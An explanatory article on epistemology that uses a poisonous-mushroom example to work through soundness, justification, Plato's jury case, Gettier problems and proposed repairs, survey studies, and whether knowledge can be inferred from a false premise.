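# Correct conclusions reached on unsound reasons: knowledge, right action and moral judgment

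## Truth, soundness and justification

People often reach true conclusions, or do the right thing, for bad reasons. They may rely on a false premise, for example, or take a step that does not follow. In epistemology, the theory of knowledge, philosophers ask what a person needs besides being right to know something, and in ethics they ask what a person needs besides doing the right thing to deserve credit for it. Work in both fields relies on a few distinctions that ordinary speech tends to blur, most importantly the distinction between a true conclusion and a good reason for drawing it.

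Suppose Nadia finds her brother about to fry some mushrooms he picked in the woods. She reasons that all mushrooms with white gills are poisonous and that these have white gills, so these are poisonous. She throws them away. Her rule is false, because oyster mushrooms have white gills and are edible. But the mushrooms in the pan were death caps, and eating them could well have killed him.

Nadia was right that the mushrooms were poisonous, but she arguably didn't know it, since by her rule she would have judged a basket of edible oyster mushrooms poisonous just as confidently. There are also the questions of whether throwing the mushrooms away was the right thing to do, given how she came to do it, and whether she deserves credit for saving her brother. The answers can differ. Someone could think that she did what she ought to have done, for example, and still deny that she knew the mushrooms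 were poisonous.

### Valid and sound arguments

The most familiar way to find fault with Nadia's reasoning comes from logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and also has only true premises. Any other argument is unsound. Here is Nadia's, with the truth of each line marked:

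- All mushrooms with white gills are poisonous. (False)
- These mushrooms have white gills. (True)
- Therefore, these mushrooms are poisonous. (True)

The argument is valid because if every white-gilled mushroom were poisonous and these had white gills, these would have to be poisonous. It is unsound because the rule is false. The argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion, even though the conclusion is true. If her brother had picked oyster mushrooms, the same reasoning would have led her to a false conclusion.

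An argument can also fail with every line true. Suppose Nadia had reasoned like this:

- All death caps have white gills. (True)
- These mushrooms have white gills. (True)
- Therefore, these mushrooms are death caps. (True)

This argument is invalid, since oyster mushrooms would fit both premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the same form, which infers that John Paul II is a pope because every pope lives at the Vatican and he lives there too. One can show that the form is invalid by finding another argument of that form with true premises and a plainly false conclusion. For example, all basketballs are round and the Earth is round, but the Earth is not a basketball.

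Faults of this kind are hard to see when everybody already accepts the conclusion. *Philosophy 112*, a set of notes for a logic course, gives this example: some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, so no ducks are mammals. Most readers will accept the argument because they already know that ducks aren't mammals. But the premises concern only *some* ducks, and they leave open the possibility that other ducks are mammals.

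A true conclusion is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an argument. As an open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective points out, an argument with true premises and a false conclusion must be invalid, but every other combination of truth and falsehood can occur in both valid and invalid arguments.

The same facts explain why refuting an argument does not refute its conclusion. Soundness guarantees truth, but unsoundness does not guarantee falsehood. If a friend points out to Nadia that oyster mushrooms have white gills, he has destroyed her argument and shown nothing about the mushrooms in the pan. Her brother would be very unwise to start frying again on the strength of the correction. What a refutation does is take away support. If the argument was all that Nadia had to go on, she should now suspend judgment, which is a different thing from concluding that the mushrooms are safe.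 (A string of failed arguments can be some evidence against a claim, if able people have looked hard for a good one and would probably have found it. But that is a further argument, and it needs premises of its own.)

### Truth and justification

Much everyday reasoning is not deductive. People rely on memory, the word of others and evidence that makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. For such cases, epistemologists use the term "justification", which is broader than soundness. Justification is what makes it reasonable to believe something, whether or not it is true.

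Truth depends only on how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a coin that somebody flips and never checks. It may be true that the coin landed heads even if nobody will ever be able to tell. The entry also warns that the word "justified" can suggest that the believer must have defended the belief. Justification depends instead on whether support for the belief exists. Most people's belief that five plus five equals ten is in good order, even though they have never tried to justify it and would not know how to begin.

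Truth and justification can combine in four ways. Someone who looks up and sees a blue sky has a true and justified belief that it is blue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who believes the sky is blue because a horoscope said so. This belief is true but unjustified. When the home team is far behind with seconds to go, spectators are justified in believing it will lose, but their belief is false if the team wins. A man who feels certain, on no particular basis, that a coin will land tails has an unjustified and false belief if it lands heads.

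In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and few epistemologists would disagree. A stricter standard would leave people with very few justified beliefs about the future or about anything they learned from others.

Unsound reasoning can therefore be reasonable. If Nadia half remembered the rule about white gills from a conversation years ago, she had little reason to rely on it. If she had instead read it in a respected field guide whose editor had made a mistake, her argument would still be unsound, because it would have the same false premise, but on most accounts her belief would be justified. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Some say it depends on the person's evidence, while others say it depends on whether the belief came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Here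 it matters only that criticizing an argument is different from criticizing the person who relied on it.

### Having a reason and believing for that reason

People do not always use the good reasons they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ingrid, who has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores all of it. Then a black cat crosses the street, and out of superstition she comes to believe that the neighbourhood is dangerous. Ingrid has good reason for her belief, so she has what epistemologists call propositional justification. But she does not hold the belief for that reason, so it is not well founded, and she lacks what they call doxastic justification.

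The difference lies in what the belief is actually based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) describes a basis as "a reason for which the belief is held". Philosophers have proposed causal and other theories of what it takes for a belief to rest on a reason, but they broadly agree that a belief's basis bears on whether it is knowledge. According to Turri's *Believing For a Reason*, a person knows something by inference only if she holds the inferred belief for a good reason.

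A related term, "operative reasons", refers to the considerations that in fact produced a belief, verdict or act. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a philosophical survey, takes the term from T. M. Scanlon and applies it to belief. In one of its examples, Bobby thinks he will meet an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so. The cookie's message is a terrible reason, but it is still his reason for the belief. In another, Jessie has a brain lesion that makes beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but she has no reason for them.

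Stated reasons are the considerations a person gives for a belief, verdict or act. They may differ from the operative reasons. When her brother complains about his lost supper, Nadia might point to the pale sac at the base of the stem, which really is a mark of the death cap. If she noticed the sac only after she had emptied the pan, she has stated a good reason that played no part in her decision. Conversely, an experienced picker may recognise a death cap from its whole appearance but, when asked to explain, repeat the mistaken claim about white gills. She has then given a bad reason for a belief she holds for a good one. Neither woman need be lying, because people can be sincerely wrong about why they believe what they do.

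With these terms in place, it is possible to sort the different faults that people have in mind when they say that somebody was right for the wrong reasons:

- A premise is false, as in Nadia's rule about white gills.
- A step is invalid, as in the inference from white gills to death caps.
- A premise is unjustified, though it may be true. A neighbour who cannot tell one mushroom from another announces that these are death caps and infers that they are poisonous. He was guessing.
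- The stated reason did no work, as when Nadia cites the sac that she had not yet seen.

A logician would call an argument unsound only if it had a false premise or an invalid step. The neighbour's argument is sound, and the one Nadia offers her brother afterwards might be too. The problem in those cases is the person's relation to the argument, which is easy to miss if one looks only at the words. Identifying this problem also takes a different kind of evidence. One can check a premise about mushrooms in a field guide, but finding out what moved Nadia requires evidence about her.

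### The jury in the *Theaetetus*

Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BCE, contains one of the best-known statements of the idea that a person can be right without knowing. Theaetetus, a young man talking with Socrates, proposes that knowledge is simply true opinion (Fowler's 1921 translation; other translators write "belief" or "judgment"). He says that true opinion is free from error and that all its results are good.

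Socrates answers that a whole profession proves him wrong. Orators and lawyers persuade people without teaching them. An Athenian court limited speeches by a water-clock, which left too little time to adequately teach the jurors the truth about a robbery or an assault they had not witnessed. A speaker can still persuade them of something true, and they then reach the right verdict about something only an eyewitness could know. They have a true opinion but no knowledge. Socrates concludes that the two must be different, because if they were the same, even the best juror could never judge correctly without knowing.

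Plato's text does not require the lawyer to be a trickster, though modern retellings sometimes make him one; in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he uses sophistry. Socrates describes the jurors as "justly persuaded", and nothing he says rules out that every statement they heard was true. So the case differs from Nadia's, which has an identifiable false premise.

Scholars disagree about what the jurors lack, because Socrates gives two explanations: they were persuaded in the short time the clock allowed instead of being taught, and they did not see the crime. *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c* (Nawar 2013) discusses a puzzle that the classicist Myles Burnyeat found here. The first explanation implies that jurors with more time could come to know what happened, but the second implies that no amount of time would help. Nawar replies that Socrates requires seeing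 only for certain matters, and that he adds the point about persuasion to show that the jurors would fall short even if seeing were not required. On Nawar's reading, both explanations rest on the idea that a person who knows something gets it right through a capacity of her own, whereas the jurors owe their correct verdict to the speaker's skill. Burnyeat thought that Plato was chiefly concerned with understanding, so that knowing something requires grasping the explanation of it. On either reading, reliable information would not be enough to turn the jurors' opinion into knowledge.

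Theaetetus then remembers another definition, that knowledge is true opinion accompanied by an account, or reasoned explanation. The dialogue eventually rejects this too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, the jury example already seems to count against this definition, if the jurors can be said to have an account. They could, after all, repeat what the lawyer told them.

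### Knowledge as justified true belief

In modern epistemology the usual starting point is a three-part definition. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P; and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, and philosophers usually apply it to the belief as the person actually holds it. Ingrid therefore does not know that the neighbourhood is dangerous, despite all the evidence she could have used. Some philosophers recognise a weaker sense of "know" that requires only true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Hawthorne's example of a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria and may simply count the right answers. Nadia knew in this sense. Most philosophers who accept it agree that there is also a stronger sense, and that a theory of knowledge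 should explain the stronger one.

Historians increasingly doubt the common textbook claim, found in OpenStax's *Knowledge*, that the three-part definition is the traditional view and goes back to Plato. In *Justified True Belief*, Verhaegh (2025) examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found few attempts to define knowledge. Many philosophers of the period denied that knowledge is a kind of belief, and as late as 1949 A. D. Woozley called this denial the traditional view, though he rejected it himself. Definitions along the lines of justified true belief gained ground in the 1940s and 1950s, largely through Woozley, A. J. Ayer and Norman Malcolm. According to Verhaegh, scholars began to read Plato as a supporter only from the mid-1950s. The definition is therefore better treated as a convenient twentieth-century analysis than as a long-settled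 view.

The definition is convenient because it clearly settles the case of the Nadia who half remembered her rule. Her belief was true but unjustified, so she did not know. The Nadia who trusted a respected field guide is harder to classify. Her belief that the mushrooms were poisonous was true and justified, so she meets all three conditions. Yet the field guide was wrong about white gills, and she was right only by luck. Gettier used cases with the same structure to argue that a justified belief can be true by luck, and that the definition therefore counts some beliefs as knowledge when they are not.

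## Gettier cases and beliefs that are true by luck

The Nadia who trusted her field guide had a true and justified belief, but she seems not to have known that the mushrooms were poisonous. Gettier's paper contains two stories with the same structure. He argued that they refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, along with two definitions that Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer had recently published. In place of justification, Chisholm required "adequate evidence" and Ayer required "the right to be sure".

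Gettier's argument assumes that a justified belief can be false, and it also relies on a principle about deduction. Suppose a person is justified in believing P, and P entails Q, so Q must be true if P is. According to Gettier, if she deduces Q from P and accepts it as a result, she is justified in believing Q as well. This is hard to deny, since people extend their reasonable beliefs by deduction all the time. But it means that even if P is false, she can be justified in believing Q, which may be true for some unrelated reason.

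### The ten coins and the Ford

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith (for some reason) counted the coins in Jones's pocket. He reasons like this:

- Jones will get the job, and he has ten coins in his pocket. (False)
- Therefore, the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. (True)

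The step is valid, but the premise is false because the company is going to hire Smith. The conclusion is still true because Smith, without realising it, has ten coins in his own pocket. So Smith correctly deduced a true belief from a premise he had strong evidence for. Gettier thought it clear that Smith doesn't know the conclusion, because the coins in Smith's pocket make it true, while Smith bases his belief on a count of the coins in Jones's pocket.

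In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered him a ride in one. Smith also has a friend called Brown, and no idea where Brown is. He picks a city at random and reasons:

- Jones owns a Ford. (False)
- Therefore, either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. (True)

An "either–or" statement of this kind is true if at least one side is true, so the step is valid whatever Smith puts on the other side. Jones is driving a rented car and owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith drew the same inference with Boston and with Brest-Litovsk in place of Barcelona. Both of those conclusions were false, but they rested on the same evidence and an equally valid step, so nothing in Smith's reasoning distinguishes them from the true one.

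### Clocks, mirages and mist

Philosophers had described similar cases long before 1963. The best-known is Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, from his 1948 book *Human Knowledge*. In the version on Cambridge University Press's blog, a clock stopped at 9:12 yesterday, and somebody who glances at it at 9:12 today forms a true belief about the time. Russell used the example only to show that some true beliefs are not knowledge. It becomes an objection to the three-part definition if one adds, as OpenStax does, that the clock had a reputation for reliability, which gave that person good reason to trust it.

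A much older example comes from India. Travellers looking for water on a hot day mistake a mirage for water, but when they reach the spot, they find water under a rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this example to the Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, while OpenStax credits it to Dharmakīrti, an earlier philosopher whose works Dharmottara commented on. Both rely on the same modern study, which quotes the passage as Dharmottara's. In another case, which Das uses in a paper on Indian theories of knowledge, someone mistakes mist on a hill for smoke and infers that there is a fire there, which is true. Peter of Mantua, a fourteenth-century Italian philosopher, imagined a man who sees Plato running beside him, takes him for Socrates and concludes that Socrates is running. The conclusion is true because Socrates is running in Rome.

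### Ruling out false premises

In both of Gettier's cases, Smith infers his true belief from a falsehood, and an obvious repair is to forbid that. Michael Clark proposed a condition of this kind in 1963, the year of Gettier's paper, and Gilbert Harman later defended one under the name "no false lemmas" (a lemma is an intermediate step in an argument). On this proposal, S knows that P if and only if S has a justified true belief that P and did not infer it from any falsehood.

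This gives the right result in the coin and Ford cases. It also gives the right result in the clock and mirage cases, assuming that the passer-by relied on the belief that the clock was working and that the travellers took the shimmer to be water.

But the false premise is fairly easy to remove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* describes a variation by Richard Feldman in which Smith never believes that Jones will get the job. He believes only that the president *told* him so, which is true, and infers the conclusion about the ten coins directly from that. He still doesn't seem to know that the conclusion is true.

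Other cases involve perception, where it is doubtful that people infer anything. In Chisholm's example, you look into a field and see what looks exactly like a sheep. You believe that there is a sheep in the field, and there is one, but it is hidden behind a hill. What you see is a dog disguised as a sheep. A defender of the repair can say that you must have inferred your belief from the false premise "that is a sheep". Whether people who glance at a field really reason this way is a question about psychology, and many philosophers think that the experience supports the belief directly.

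The fake-barn case, which Carl Ginet invented and Alvin Goldman published in 1976, is harder to handle in this way. Henry is driving through a county where, unknown to him, nearly everything that looks like a barn is a facade that would fool anyone on the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and thinks "that is a barn". He is looking at a barn, so he isn't reasoning from a false belief about it. Yet he would have thought the same of any of the facades, and most philosophers have said that he doesn't know it is a barn. This verdict is less firm than the one about Smith, though, and some epistemologists don't count the example as a Gettier case at all.

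The repair may also exclude too much, because most people probably rely on some false belief whenever they form a new one. Keith Lehrer suggested that a false belief should rule out knowledge only if dropping it would seriously weaken the person's support for her conclusion. Someone with nine accurate witnesses and one mistaken witness could then still know what happened. The next section discusses a more direct challenge, from cases in which a person seems to know something by inferring it from a false premise.

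### Why the problem keeps coming back

In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a recipe for producing new Gettier cases. It applies to any definition of knowledge that adds a further condition to justified true belief, provided that a belief could be justified and meet that condition while still being false. The recipe starts with such a false belief and changes the story so that the belief comes out true by luck. In her example, Mary, who has good eyesight, sees a man in the living room and concludes that her husband is there. The man is her husband's brother, who looks very like him. If her husband is also in the room, where she hasn't seen him, Mary's belief is true even though she is no better informed than before.

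If Zagzebski is right, a repair can succeed only if no false belief could meet its conditions. One way to ensure this is to require that justification guarantee truth, in which case Smith was never justified. A few philosophers accept this, but the usual objection is that people would then be justified in believing very little, and so would know very little.

Another approach requires a connection between the belief and the fact. In the simplest version of Goldman's 1967 proposal, someone knows that P only if the fact that P causes their belief that P. Smith's own coins didn't help cause his belief, so he doesn't know. But the real barn did cause Henry's belief, so this requirement doesn't rule out his case. The first case can also be changed to meet the requirement. Suppose the president named Jones as a joke because he had already chosen Smith, and the jingling in Smith's own pocket gave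 him the idea of counting Jones's coins. The facts about Smith now help cause his belief, but he still seems not to know. A supporter of the causal theory has to say that they cause it in the wrong way, and there is no agreed account of which ways are wrong.

### Truths that would defeat the belief

Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed in 1969 that knowledge is justified true belief with no defeaters. A defeater is a truth the person has overlooked that would leave her with too little support for her belief if she added it to her evidence. Smith's defeater is that Jones will not get the job, and Henry's is that almost all the barns around him are facades, so on this account neither of them has knowledge.

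However, some truths would undermine a belief that is nonetheless perfectly good. Lehrer and Paxson described a man who sees Tom Grabit, a student he recognises, steal a book from a library. Unknown to the man, Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away that day and that his identical twin was in the library. It is true that she said this, and if the man learned only that, he would start to doubt what he saw. But there is no twin, and Tom's mother is a pathological liar. The man surely knew all along who took the book.

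We therefore need to distinguish genuine defeaters from misleading ones, which is difficult without first deciding who knows what. Defining a misleading defeater as one that further truths would cancel seems to include Smith's defeater too. If he learned that he would get the job himself and that he had ten coins in his pocket, he would again have excellent reason to believe that the man who will get the job has ten coins.

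A similar difficulty is how much a truth must weaken a belief to defeat it. OpenStax cites research suggesting that people tell about one lie a day on average. So when someone tells you something, she has often lied that day. If that fact were enough to defeat your belief in what she says, you would learn little from conversation.

### Sensitivity and safety

Some philosophers have looked instead at what the person would have believed in other circumstances. Robert Nozick (1981) held that a belief is knowledge only if it is *sensitive*, meaning that the person would not have held it if it had been false.

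Smith's belief fails this test. If he had been carrying nine coins, the man who was going to get the job would not have had ten, but Smith would still have believed that he did, because he had counted Jones's coins. The travellers' belief also fails, since they would have expected water even if there had been none under the rock.

Whether Henry knows, on Nozick's test, depends on details that seem irrelevant. If a facade would have stood in that spot had there been no barn, his belief is insensitive. But if the ground there was unsuitable for a facade, he would have seen an empty field, and so he does know. Saul Kripke extended this objection by supposing that all the real barns are red and all the facades green, and that Henry has no idea that colour matters. Had there been no red barn in front of him, Henry would not have believed that there was one. So on Nozick's test he can know that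 he is looking at a red barn without knowing that he is looking at a barn.

Most epistemologists gave up sensitivity because of an objection about scepticism. Suppose George can see his hands and knows that he has them. If he were instead a handless victim of an evil demon that deceived him into thinking he had hands, he would still believe that he wasn't. His belief that he isn't such a victim is therefore insensitive, so if knowledge requires sensitivity, he doesn't know it. Keith DeRose called it "abominable" to say that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't the demon's handless victim.

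Ernest Sosa suggested in 1999 that philosophers had the condition backwards and should ask whether P would be true if the person believed it, rather than what she would believe if P were false. A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. In terms of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, P must be true in all the nearby worlds in which she believes it.

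Safety handles George's case well. If demons don't exist, or never come near him, his belief that no demon is deceiving him could not easily have been false, even though he would still have held it if it were. Smith's belief is unsafe, because he could easily have had one more or one fewer coin in his pocket. Whether Henry's belief is safe depends on which beliefs count as "formed in the same way". If they include those he would have formed about the facades further down the road, his belief is unsafe. If they include only beliefs about the barn in front of him, the answer is less clear, since a real barn could not easily have been a facade.

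Juan Comesaña offered a counterexample in 2005. The host of a Halloween party has asked Judy to give all the guests correct directions to the house. But the host doesn't want Michael to come, and if Judy sees him, the party will move to another house. One guest almost wears a realistic Michael costume when he goes to ask Judy for directions, but decides against it. She gives him the directions and he believes them. He seems to know where the party is, although he would have been wrong if he had worn the costume.

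A defender of safety can reply that the world in which he wears the costume isn't close enough to count, but then she needs to explain what makes a world close. Timothy Williamson, who accepts that knowledge requires safety, concedes that we may have to decide whether somebody knows before we can decide whether his belief is safe. Williamson can accept this because he thinks it is a mistake to try to define knowledge in more basic terms, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to use safety in a definition.

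### Success through ability

Sosa's later work compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot can be skilful and hit the target without hitting it *because* it was skilful. Suppose a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another happens to blow it back. Sosa calls a shot *apt* only if its success manifests the archer's skill, and this one's doesn't. Similarly, he says, a belief is apt if it is true in a way that manifests the believer's skill, and knowledge is apt belief.

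This seems to explain what is wrong with Smith's belief. Smith reasoned well, just as the archer aimed well, but the president's false assurance misled him, and the coins in his own pocket happened to make his belief true. The explanation also resembles Nawar's reading of the jury in the *Theaetetus*, on which the jurors lack knowledge because their correct verdict is due to the speaker's skill rather than their own.

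Henry's case is difficult for the view that knowledge is success through ability. He has good eyesight, can recognise a barn, and is looking straight at one in daylight, so he seems to succeed through ability. Some of Sosa's sympathisers reply that Henry lacks the ability to recognise barns while he is in that county, just as somebody might be unable to tell gold from brass in a shop full of perfect imitations. Others say that he keeps the ability, but that his success there owes more to luck. Sosa himself accepts that Henry knows, but says that he lacks a better state, "reflective knowledge", and that this is why people hesitate to say he knows.

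The first two replies both bring luck, or something close to it, back in. Anyone who says that Henry's surroundings can take away his ability without changing him or the barn has to explain which surroundings do this. The obvious answer is surroundings in which he could easily have been wrong.

### Which kinds of luck matter

Peter Unger suggested in 1968 that a belief is knowledge only if it isn't true by accident. Almost everyone says something similar when first explaining why Smith lacks knowledge. But a definition of knowledge can't exclude all luck. Suppose a woman wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and corrects many of her mistaken beliefs by reading it. She was lucky to win it, but she knows what she learned from it.

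Duncan Pritchard's distinction between two kinds of luck explains the difference. *Evidential luck* is luck in having the evidence one has, as with the raffle. *Veritic luck* is luck that the belief is true, given how the person formed it. Pritchard argues that only veritic luck prevents knowledge. Suppose Nadia misses her bus, wanders into a market and meets a mushroom expert, who looks at her brother's basket and tells her that it is full of death caps. She has this evidence by luck, but once she has it she is unlikely to be wrong. In the case of the faulty field guide, Nadia got her evidence in an ordinary way but was lucky that the belief she based on it was true.

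Pritchard later distinguished the barn case from Gettier's own cases. Smith's evidence is not properly connected to the fact that makes his belief true, and the belief is true only by coincidence. Henry has that connection because he sees the barn clearly. The luck lies entirely in his surroundings, which is why Pritchard calls it *environmental* luck. This difference helps explain why people who agree about Smith can disagree about Henry.

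The distinction doesn't settle how much luck is too much. Everyone is in some sense lucky not to be deceived by a demon, and few philosophers want that to rule out knowledge. Pritchard has since suggested talking about risk instead, so that a belief isn't knowledge if the risk of its being false was too great. Anyone who adopts this view still has to say how much risk is too much, without relying on a prior judgment about who knows.

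### Do other people agree?

All these theories assume that Smith doesn't know. Philosophers have usually tested this on themselves, their colleagues and their students. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published a study suggesting that the answer depends on who is asked. In one of their stories, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He hasn't heard that somebody stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The researchers asked students whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

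Of the 66 Western students, 74% said he only believes it. But 57% of the 23 students of East Asian descent, and 61% of the 23 from the Indian subcontinent, said he really knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such findings preliminary but suggestive, because they raise the possibility that the philosophers' verdict reflects their background or training.

The groups were so small that the majority among the East Asian students would have gone the other way if two of them had changed their answers. Jennifer Nagel and colleagues (2013), Hamid Seyedsayamdost (2015), and Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan (2015) later looked for differences of this kind and found none. Edouard Machery and colleagues then tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and reported that people in all four countries tended to deny knowledge in some cases of justified true belief. In 2024 a large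 group of laboratories published a study that gave three stories to 4,724 people in 19 regions. Participants attributed knowledge less often when the belief was true by luck than when it was true in the ordinary way, though the size of the effect varied considerably from story to story.

So the verdict about cases like Smith's seems to be widely shared, but the verdict about the barns is not. David Colaço and colleagues (2014) found that people without philosophical training tended to say that someone in Henry's position *does* know. This gives Sosa some support and is a reason to be careful about rejecting a theory of knowledge only because it gives the wrong answer about Henry.

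The wording of such questions can also affect the answers. Asking whether somebody "really" knows may encourage people to be strict. Translation can make them more lenient, because the Hindi word *jñāna*, an obvious choice for "knowledge", can mean cognition in general. A Hindi speaker who says that Bob has it may mean only that Bob has had the thought.

### Philosophers who disagree

According to Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, most philosophers accept that Gettier's result is genuine, but a small and growing number, including Hetherington himself, do not. He agrees that Smith was lucky and came close to having a false belief, and therefore to not knowing. But he argues that a person who nearly failed to know something may still have known it. In his view, Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, but this knowledge is of poor quality because Smith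 could so easily have lacked it. He suggests that calling it knowledge sounds odd because people hardly ever come across knowledge that depends on so much luck.

Hetherington is right that "Smith doesn't know" doesn't follow from "Smith was lucky" without a further premise. His own view, that Smith does know, is less persuasive. Asked which man he had in mind, Smith would point to Jones, and he would give up his belief at once if he learned the truth about Jones. It is unclear what we gain by saying that Smith knew.

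Brian Weatherson (2003), whom Das also names as an exception to the general search for anti-luck conditions, suggests that philosophers should perhaps have kept the three-part definition and tried to explain why Gettier's stories mislead us. He argues that the definition is simple and gives the right answer nearly all the time, while the proposed replacements are complicated and have counterexamples of their own. In other subjects, people are willing to give up a confident judgment about a particular case to keep a good theory, as they did with the once obvious judgment that whales were fish.

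Showing that almost everybody shares the verdict about Smith would not refute this, since a mistake can be universal, but it would make the mistake harder to explain. People give the same verdict about clocks, mirages and Fords, and people in India gave it twelve centuries before Gettier. If the verdict is an error, a defender of the simple definition needs to explain where such a stable error comes from.

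Mark Kaplan argued instead, in 1985, that if knowledge excludes Gettier cases, people who are trying to find things out have little reason to care about knowledge. Smith did everything one could ask of him, and caring about knowledge rather than justified true belief would not have led him to do anything differently.

Finally, Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson, like Hawthorne, have defended the weaker sense of "know", in which every student with the right answer about Vienna knows it. Opponents reply that this is loose talk. Even if it is literally true, it does little to help the three-part definition, because in this sense Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, but so would someone who had guessed it.

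## Knowledge inferred from a false premise

In both of Gettier's stories Smith reaches his conclusion through a falsehood, and so does the Nadia who trusted her field guide. It is tempting to draw a general rule from such cases, which epistemologists call counter-closure:

If S knows that Q, and believes Q solely because she competently deduced it from premises including P, then S knows that P.

Counter-closure is named after the more familiar closure principle, under which S knows a conclusion if she competently deduces it from premises she knows. Under counter-closure, S can know a conclusion solely by deducing it from premises only if she knows those premises. Since nobody can know something false, the principle implies that nobody can know a conclusion solely by deducing it from a false premise. Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, defends a broader version that also covers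 premises that make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it.

The rule fits how people challenge each other. If a woman says she knows the library is closed because it is Sunday, someone can fairly object that she doesn't know what day it is. *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma* (Alves, 2025) traces the idea that only knowledge produces knowledge to Aristotle and calls it the mainstream view.

Ball and Blome-Tillmann (2014), in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*, also give a theoretical argument for it, which starts from the claim, associated with Timothy Williamson, that only knowledge can justify a belief. Suppose S knows that Q and believes it solely because she deduced it from P. Knowledge requires justification, and only her belief that P could justify her belief that Q. If only knowledge can do that, she must know that P. The argument is valid, but it depends mainly on the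 starting claim. Gettier assumed that a reasonable false belief can justify what a person deduces from it, and anyone who agrees with him has no reason to accept the argument.

### Fifty-three listeners

Ted Warfield's 2005 paper *Knowledge from Falsehood* contains the best-known counterexample. A lecturer has brought 100 handouts to a talk. He counts the audience with some care, gets 53, and reasons:

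- There are 53 people at my talk. (False)
- Therefore, my 100 handouts are enough. (True)

Somebody changed seats during the count and he counted that person twice, so there are only 52 people in the room.

Peter Klein published a similar case in 2008. A professor seems to remember his secretary telling him on Friday that he has an appointment with a student on Monday. He infers that he has an appointment on Monday, and he does. His secretary actually told him on Thursday.

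Most readers think that the lecturer knows he has enough handouts and that the professor knows he has an appointment. If a colleague asked whether anyone knew if there were enough handouts, it would be very odd to say that the lecturer didn't because he had miscounted by one. Neither man seems to have been right by luck. The lecturer's mistake didn't affect his conclusion, and almost no other mistake he was likely to make would have affected it either.

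Turri, in *Knowledge From Falsehood* (2019), tested whether people outside philosophy agree. He gave each of 240 US adults one of two short stories. In one, Michael has bet that an actress will not wear a red dress to a ceremony. He sees a photograph in which the dress looks blue, and says that it is blue, so it is not red. The dress is really blue, green or red, depending on the version. Participants rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether Michael knew that the dress was blue and whether he knew that it was not red.

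When the dress was green, the average rating was 3.48 for knowing that it was blue but 6.08 for knowing that it was not red. The second figure is close to the 6.31 that people gave when the dress was blue. In the other story, a birthday present looked like a baby gerbil, and Michelle inferred from this that it was a rodent. When it was a baby mouse, the averages were 2.93 for the premise and 5.57 for the conclusion. Participants also firmly rejected the statements that the dress was blue and that the animal was a gerbil, so they weren't treating a premise that was only close to true as true. A pilot study with 80 other people confirmed that readers took Michael and Michelle to be inferring the conclusion from the false premise.

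People don't count every true conclusion drawn from a false premise as knowledge. Turri contrasts his results with earlier studies of luck, in which people denied that the character knew. In one kind of story, a woman takes a stone from a jeweller's diamond display, puts it in her pocket and thinks she has a diamond there. The stone is a fake, but long ago her grandmother sewed a real diamond into the pocket's lining.

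The experiment is small and can't settle whether counter-closure is true. Montminy had already pointed out that when readers say the lecturer knows, they are not saying *how* he knows. They may have no view about whether his knowledge comes from the false premise. Turri accepts that this is possible and suggests further experiments on it. But he has shown that denying the lecturer's knowledge outright would conflict with ordinary judgment.

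### How far out the count could be

Suppose that in the handout case a careful count of the room is rarely off by more than five, roughly the figure Hofmann and Kohl (2025) use in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*. If the lecturer counts 53, there are very probably between 48 and 58 people present, and 100 handouts are enough for any of those numbers. The conclusion would be false only if at least 101 people were present, which would mean the lecturer had missed at least 48 of them.

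Suppose instead that he has 53 handouts and everything else is the same. He counts 53 people and concludes that he has enough handouts, which is true because there are 52 people. But if there had been 54 people and he had missed one instead of counting one twice, he would have reached the same count and the same conclusion, and he would have been one handout short.

If he counts *c* people and his count is accurate to within *m*, there could easily be as many as *c* + *m* people in the room, so his *h* handouts are safely enough only if *h* is at least *c* + *m*. With a count of 53 and a margin of five, he needs 58. Pritchard (2023), in *Knowledge from Error and Anti-Risk Virtue Epistemology*, makes the same point with a speaker who has 100 handouts and counts 99 people when there are 98. Pritchard thinks nobody would be tempted to say that this speaker knows he has enough.

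| Handouts | Count | People present | Likely range | Enough for the whole range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
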